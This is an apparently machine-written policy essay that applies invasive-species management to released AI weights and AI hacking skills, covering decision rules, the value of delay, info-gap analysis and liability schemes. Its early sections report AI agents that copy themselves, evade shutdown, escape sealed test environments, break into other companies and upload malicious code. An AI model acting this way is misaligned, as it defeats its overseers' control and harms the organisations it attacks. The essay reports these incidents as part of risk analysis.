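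This average can hide the evolution that worries Müller and colleagues. As an invented example, suppose 99 of the 100 agents leave 0.8 successors each, but one is better at evading shutdown, leaves 1.2, and passes the ability on. The expected population falls to about 16 by the twelfth generation, then rises past 100 by the twenty-sixth. A defender who looked only at the early decline would think the controls were working. Regulators should therefore track whether some versions survive better than others, as well as the number of agents.

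### What self-spreading AI has done so far

Experiments suggest that AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who reported that systems did so without explicit prompting. They also cite *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), in which models made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

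Agents have also escaped from test environments. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's agents operated on the internet for several days before the company noticed, and they broke into Hugging Face and other companies. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April 2026. One model uploaded malicious code to a software repository. The center does not report that any model copied its weights to an outside computer.

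For AI agents to form a lasting population, each copy would need enough computing power to run, and the agents would have to make new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. Ordinary computer viruses are small enough to run almost anywhere, whereas a copy of GLM-5.3 needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has and would be harder to hide. Neither Boudry nor Müller and colleagues cite an AI population that has sustained itself outside human control.

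People already download released weights millions of times a month, and those downloads could make self-spreading agents harder to stop. If an agent relied on a hosted model, the host could cut off its access, but an agent running on downloaded weights could continue until people found and shut down every computer it was using. Even then, anyone who still had the files could start it again.

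## Decision rules when a hazard will never be gone

A government dealing with released model weights, or with a hacking skill that many developers can reproduce, has no end date to aim for, whereas a campaign to eradicate fire ants can in principle finish. The government still has to decide what to do each year, and saving money this year may make the problem bigger next year.

### A policy instead of a target

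Economists approach such problems by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state managers might observe. They judge it by its total cost over time, including any damage that continues, with later costs discounted to present value. The best policy satisfies

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s*′)]/(1 + *r*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the lowest possible total cost starting from state *s*, *c*(*s*, *a*) is this year's cost if managers take action *a*, *s*′ is next year's state, E is the expected value, and *r* is the discount rate. Managers should choose the action that minimizes this year's cost plus expected future costs.

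Suppose a pest does $10 million of damage a year when it is scarce and $100 million when it is abundant. While it is scarce, maintenance costing $20 million a year cuts the chance of a resurgence the next year from 40% to 5%. Once abundant, it stays abundant unless managers run a $60 million campaign, which has a 50% chance each year of making it scarce again. The table shows four policies, all starting with a scarce pest and using a 5% discount rate.

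| When scarce | When abundant | First-year cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Campaign | $30m | $858m |
| Maintenance | Nothing | $30m | $1,365m |
| Nothing | Campaign | $10m | $1,536m |
| Nothing | Nothing | $10m | $1,890m |

Waiting for visible damage saves $20 million in the first year but costs about $680 million more in total than the best policy. Skipping maintenance for just one year also saves $20 million but adds about $76 million to expected later costs.

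In Tse and colleagues' framework, whether an AI release is acceptable depends on both what models can do and how strong society's defences are. The state used in the decision rule therefore has to include both, so a government can't track test scores alone. Releasing a model can strengthen defences by giving defenders access to it, but it lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

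### Rules and their conditions

The eight cases support seven rules, each of which makes sense only under certain conditions.

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Act early | Someone can do something useful with the warning |
| Attempt removal | Removal outpaces spread, nothing new arrives, and every individual or copy is within reach |
| Change strategy at a trigger agreed in advance | Managers can observe the trigger and have the money and authority to respond |
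| Buy delay | The next month of delay is worth more than it costs |
| Hold the hazard at a tolerable level | Society can recover from the harm that remains |
| Protect funding when the problem looks small | The hazard would return if work stopped |
| Review the strategy on a schedule | Reviewers are free to recommend a different one |

Triggers matter because agencies often change strategy without deciding to. Hester and Bland observe that many programmes set out to eradicate a pest and switch to another strategy by default when eradication proves too difficult. *A Decision-making Guide for Invasive Species Program Managers* (Continental Dialogue on Non-Native Forest Insects and Diseases, 2011) advises planning "off-ramps and on-ramps" so that managers know beforehand when to leave a strategy and when to return to it.

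For weeds, a computer model called the Switching Point Tool calculates two infestation sizes by minimizing the combined cost of control and damage. Above the first, eradication is no longer the best choice. At the second, managers should apply just enough control to keep the infestation from growing.

A similar plan for AI hacking might look like this.

| What testers observe | Main response | Trigger for moving to the next row |
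|---|---|---|
| No model has the skill | Build harder tests and fix known weaknesses | A closed model passes the tests |
| Only hosted models have it | Secure the weights and give defenders early access | An open-weight model comes close to passing |
| Open-weight models have it but need data-centre hardware | Have cloud companies check large customers, and help the slowest defenders | The skill runs on ordinary computers |
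| It runs on ordinary computers | Maintain defences and prosecute abusers | None |

A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If a hazard doubles every six months and a response takes a year to organize, managers who want the response ready by the time the hazard reaches a certain level must start organizing it when the hazard is at a quarter of that level. Setting the level for relaxing controls below the level for tightening them also helps. Otherwise, small yearly changes in an index could repeatedly start and stop an expensive programme.

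Reviews should look for new opportunities as well as failures. Hester and Bland note that a new vaccine, sensor or biological control agent can make a discarded strategy feasible again. Yearly reviews alone would be too infrequent for AI, since GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2. A government could schedule reviews every few months, and an extra one whenever a model meets a trigger condition.

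Funding is hardest to defend when a programme is working, because legislators may see little damage and conclude that the programme isn't needed. The Continental Dialogue on Non-Native Forest Insects and Diseases warns that long-term control looks cheaper than eradication partly because governments can vary its budget from year to year. Cuts can lead to irreversible damage. Fixing the budget for several years reduces this risk, but it can also keep a useless programme going. Reviewers should therefore estimate each year how much damage the programme prevented.

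### What six months of delay is worth

Suppose a spreading AI capability would cost $1 billion a year forever. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of the loss is $20 billion. By the formula used for the spongy moth, delaying the capability by six months saves about $0.5 billion. If defenders use the time to cut all later losses by 30%, they save about $5.9 billion more. The total saving, calculated from the unrounded figures, is about $6.3 billion.

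The $5.9 billion figure is right only if defenders would never have made those improvements without the delay. Many would have made them anyway once attacks began, and the table shows how much this changes the figure. Because the delay also forgoes six months of the capability's benefits, the last column gives the yearly benefit above which the delay costs more than it saves.

| When defenders would have finished without the delay | Value of the delay | Yearly benefit at which it stops being worthwhile |
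|---|---|---|
| Before the capability arrived | $0.35bn | $0.7bn |
| Six months after it arrived | $0.5bn | $1bn |
| 18 months after | $0.8bn | $1.6bn |
| Five and a half years after | $1.8bn | $3.6bn |
| Never | $6.3bn | $12.9bn |

Someone who credits a delay with every defensive improvement made during it could therefore overstate the delay's value more than tenfold. For example, the number of vulnerabilities that defenders found with early access to Claude Mythos Preview includes any they would have found without it. A better estimate would compare how quickly software in the early-access programme and similar software outside it received fixes over the same months.

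The discount rate hardly affects the value of the delay alone, but at 10% the value of the preparation falls from $5.9 billion to $2.9 billion.

More delay is not always better, because defenders usually fix the easiest and most important things first, and later fixes help less. Suppose the first six months of delay reduce later losses by 30%, another six months raise the reduction to 35%, and neither reduction would have happened without the delay. The first six months are worth $6.3 billion and the next six $1.3 billion. If each half-year of delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits, the government should delay for six months but not for a year.

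### Limiting the worst costs in Toronto

These calculations rely on estimates that may be badly wrong. Two studies of invasive species use rules that give less weight to the expected outcome and more to what happens if things go badly.

The Asian longhorned beetle bores into maples and other trees. Canadian authorities eradicated one infestation in Toronto, then found another in nearby Mississauga in 2013. Yemshanov, Haight and colleagues (2017), in *A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions*, compared two ways to deal with the infestation. Crews could inspect trees to decide which to fell, or they could skip inspection and fell trees in suspect areas. Inspecting a tree costs $6.83 and felling one costs $1,000, but inspectors detect only about 70% of infested trees.

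The researchers simulated 2,400 scenarios for how the beetle might have spread, based partly on road traffic because the beetle appears to travel on vehicles. They required each plan to meet a safety rule, such as having at least a 95% chance of eradicating the beetle in at least 95% of the scenarios. Requiring success in every scenario could mean felling trees at most of the sites.

Even a plan that meets the safety rule could turn out to be ruinously expensive. The researchers therefore also considered the average cost in the worst 1% of scenarios, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. Managers who want to limit it can minimize

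(1 − *F*) × (expected cost) + *F* × (average cost in the worst 1%),

where a higher *F* means more concern about the worst cases.

Giving a small weight to the worst outcomes can change the decision. Suppose one plan costs $10 million in 99 scenarios out of 100 and $200 million in the other, while a more careful plan always costs $15 million. The first plan has the lower expected cost, $11.9 million, but the careful plan is better if managers give a 2% weight to the cost in the worst 1% of scenarios and a 98% weight to the expected cost.

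In the Toronto model, minimizing expected cost favoured felling without inspection. At a 70% detection rate, inspectors would miss so many infested trees that crews would still have to fell many healthy-looking ones. Limiting the worst costs favoured inspection for areas of up to about 160 hectares. Inspectors would then also visit distant places with many suitable trees, where the beetle probably wasn't present but would be very expensive to remove, and these extra visits raised the average cost. But the actual quarantine area covered about 4,600 hectares, and at that size felling without inspection remained the better plan.

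An AI developer using the same reasoning might test a coding model for dangerous biological skills even if it thought the model was unlikely to have them, because missing them could lead to serious harm.

### How wrong can the estimates be?

The Toronto study gave every scenario the same probability, but managers sometimes have no good basis even for that. Info-gap analysis leaves probabilities out and measures how wrong the estimates could be before a plan fails.

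In *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species*, Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2023) applied info-gap theory to Barrow Island, a nature reserve off Western Australia with a large natural gas project. The Asian house gecko can arrive there in cargo, and staff found and removed seven in 2015. They had to estimate 43 uncertain quantities for the study, such as how many geckos get past inspectors each year and how likely searchers are to detect them.

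Suppose every estimate could be too high or too low by up to a fraction *α*. The robustness of a budget *B* is then

the largest *α* for which the highest possible cost is no more than *B*.

In one case, the best estimates put the cost of eradicating geckos at AU$41 million. A budget of exactly that amount has zero robustness, because any unfavourable error would push the cost above it. To allow for errors of up to 10% in all the estimates, managers would need AU$410 million. Small errors compound in the model because undetected geckos spread to other sites and managers have to repeat failed eradications. Once the budget allowed for errors of about 60%, increasing it further added no robustness.

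This changes how much managers should spend on surveillance. If five geckos a year get past inspectors, managers would minimize expected cost by spending about AU$44,000 on surveillance. Under info-gap analysis, they would use twice as many traps, patrols and other surveillance measures, because the eradication budget can then withstand larger errors. Preventing geckos from getting in also increases the errors a budget can withstand. A budget of AU$500 million could withstand errors of 51% if one gecko a year got past inspectors, but only 12% if fifty did.

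The method can mislead managers who limit the wrong cost. An earlier study, *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), limited only the cost of surveillance. A programme designed to detect a population of eight geckos could withstand errors of 37.5% for about AU$40,000, while one designed to detect twenty could withstand 50% for slightly less money. By that measure, finding the geckos later looks better, although the delay makes them harder to eradicate. The researchers therefore advise against raising the target population size any further.

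A government could use info-gap analysis to test the six-month AI delay. If the delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits, it remains worthwhile even if the yearly loss and the 30% reduction are both 36% smaller than estimated and the lost benefits are 36% larger. But this assumes that defenders would never have made the same improvements without the delay. If they would have finished within 18 months of the capability's arrival, the delay is worth only $0.8 billion. Varying the original numbers by a few per cent would not reveal that mistake, so managers also need to question the assumptions behind the numbers.

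### Objections to permanent management

One objection is that planning to live with a hazard gives developers an excuse to release it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable, and a company could defend almost any release by claiming that its model's spread was inevitable too. If defences reduce the harm from each release by 30% but encourage developers to make 50% more equally risky releases, total harm rises by 5%.

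Refusing to prepare would not solve this problem, because people will need protection from models that are already public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that safety measures will not prevent every incident. Özcan and colleagues argue that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI at its source. The Singapore Consensus calls for models that better resist harmful fine-tuning, and for tests of what people could do with a maliciously altered copy. Regulators should give a developer credit only for defences that already work, because a promise to patch hospitals' computers does not yet protect patients.

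Permanent management could also mean permanent surveillance. A cloud company that checks its customers for dangerous AI use could learn about their lawful work too, and a government may keep powers it introduced for an emergency. Pest control has a similar problem. The Continental Dialogue guide notes that long-term control can require pesticides indefinitely and kill many more animals than a shorter eradication campaign.

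This is a good reason to prefer defences that do not monitor people, such as fixing software. Where governments do need monitoring, they can limit it to the largest computing customers and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. Renewal should depend on evidence that the monitoring prevented harm. But an expiry date can become a formality, as the repeated renewals of San Diego's seaweed emergency suggest, so an independent reviewer should also be able to recommend ending the powers.

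The most serious objection concerns catastrophes. Managers can learn from a bad year of lamprey damage and treat more streams the next year, but an engineered pandemic may leave no chance to correct mistakes. Discounting also makes a distant disaster look less important than it is.

Rules based on observed harm also fail, because the damage may be zero every year until the disaster. Governments would need triggers based on test results and near misses, and a limit on the probability of catastrophe rather than on average loss. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 5% over a century, the yearly chance must stay below about 0.05%. Nobody can currently measure AI risks that precisely. For capabilities that could cause mass deaths, the sensible response is to put much more effort into preventing harm before release, even if managing the consequences would be enough for ordinary hacking.

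### Who should pay

Taxpayers and affected industries usually pay to control invasive species, while the travellers, importers and ship owners who bring them in rarely do. Hester and Bland describe a 2021 proposal by Stoneham and colleagues to make importers and ship owners buy insurance from a government insurer, which would spend the premiums on biosecurity and controlling outbreaks. Premiums would depend on the risk of each cargo or vessel, so importers would have a financial reason to choose safer suppliers.

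For AI, the closest equivalent is to make developers liable for harm. LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and lets companies choose the cheapest effective precautions. Regulators, by contrast, would have to specify those precautions while the technology is still changing.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states. It would impose strict liability, so victims would not have to prove a developer was careless. It would apply only to catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, and to powerful models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that released weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or derivative within five years. Hosts, ordinary users and universities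 would be exempt from the new liability but not from other laws. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents this liability as an incentive to make models safe before release.

The five-year limit is poorly suited to a hazard that has no end date. If a released model caused the same loss every year forever, the first five years would account for only 22% of the present value of the losses at a discount rate of 5%. The limit is more reasonable if newer models soon replace the old one. Liability also works poorly if nobody can identify which model an attacker used, or if the developer cannot pay. A company with $5 billion in assets that causes $50 billion of harm can cover only a tenth of it.

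Strict liability could also discourage releases that benefit the public. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 8 and expected harm of 6, but its developer would earn only 2 because anyone can download it for free. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it, even though releasing it would leave the public better off by 2. Governments could subsidize valuable open models or charge developers only for the risk they add to what is already available.

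*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) rejects a special exemption for developers that give their models away. Courts do not excuse charities that cause harm just because their work is generous, and Choi thinks AI developers should owe the same duty to take care. That standard is less demanding than strict liability, since a developer that had taken reasonable precautions would not have to pay.

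EU countries must apply new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2025). These rules, set out in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), let people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. A company that publishes free weights and also sells hosted access to the same model might or might not be exempt. The directive does not compensate businesses for their losses, which excludes much of the damage from hacking.

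American proposals differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some claims if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Safety reports are useful, but a developer could meet these conditions and still leave victims to bear the cost.

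Ordinary insurance may cover smaller losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. For catastrophes, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that leading AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned, non-profit insurer. If a disaster bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry could share the remaining costs. Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

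Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. Investors put up the full sum in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover risks too extreme for traditional insurers and push developers towards higher safety standards. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a version in which developers of riskier AI systems pay investors a higher return. If a developer paid $30 million a year on such a bond and could halve that by making its model safer, it would have a reason to spend up to $15 million a year to do so. But investors would need reliable information about the model and an agreed way to decide whether it had caused a disaster.

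An assurance bond puts the developer's money at risk, much like the refundable licence fee that Stone and Stone suggest for AI-controlled machines. The developer deposits a sum before release and gets it back if the harm does not occur. The money is available even if the developer later goes bankrupt or is based abroad. A large deposit would exclude small companies and universities, so the amount should depend on what the model can do.

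With a permanent hazard, there is no obvious date for returning the deposit. A regulator could return part of it each year as defences improve and newer models make the old one less important, and keep the rest longer if tests show the model is still unusually dangerous.

Bonds and liability provide money mainly after something has gone wrong, but fixing software and screening DNA orders cost money every year. A regular levy on large AI developers and cloud companies would suit those costs better. Developers abroad might avoid it, and taxpayers would probably still have to pay some of the cost.
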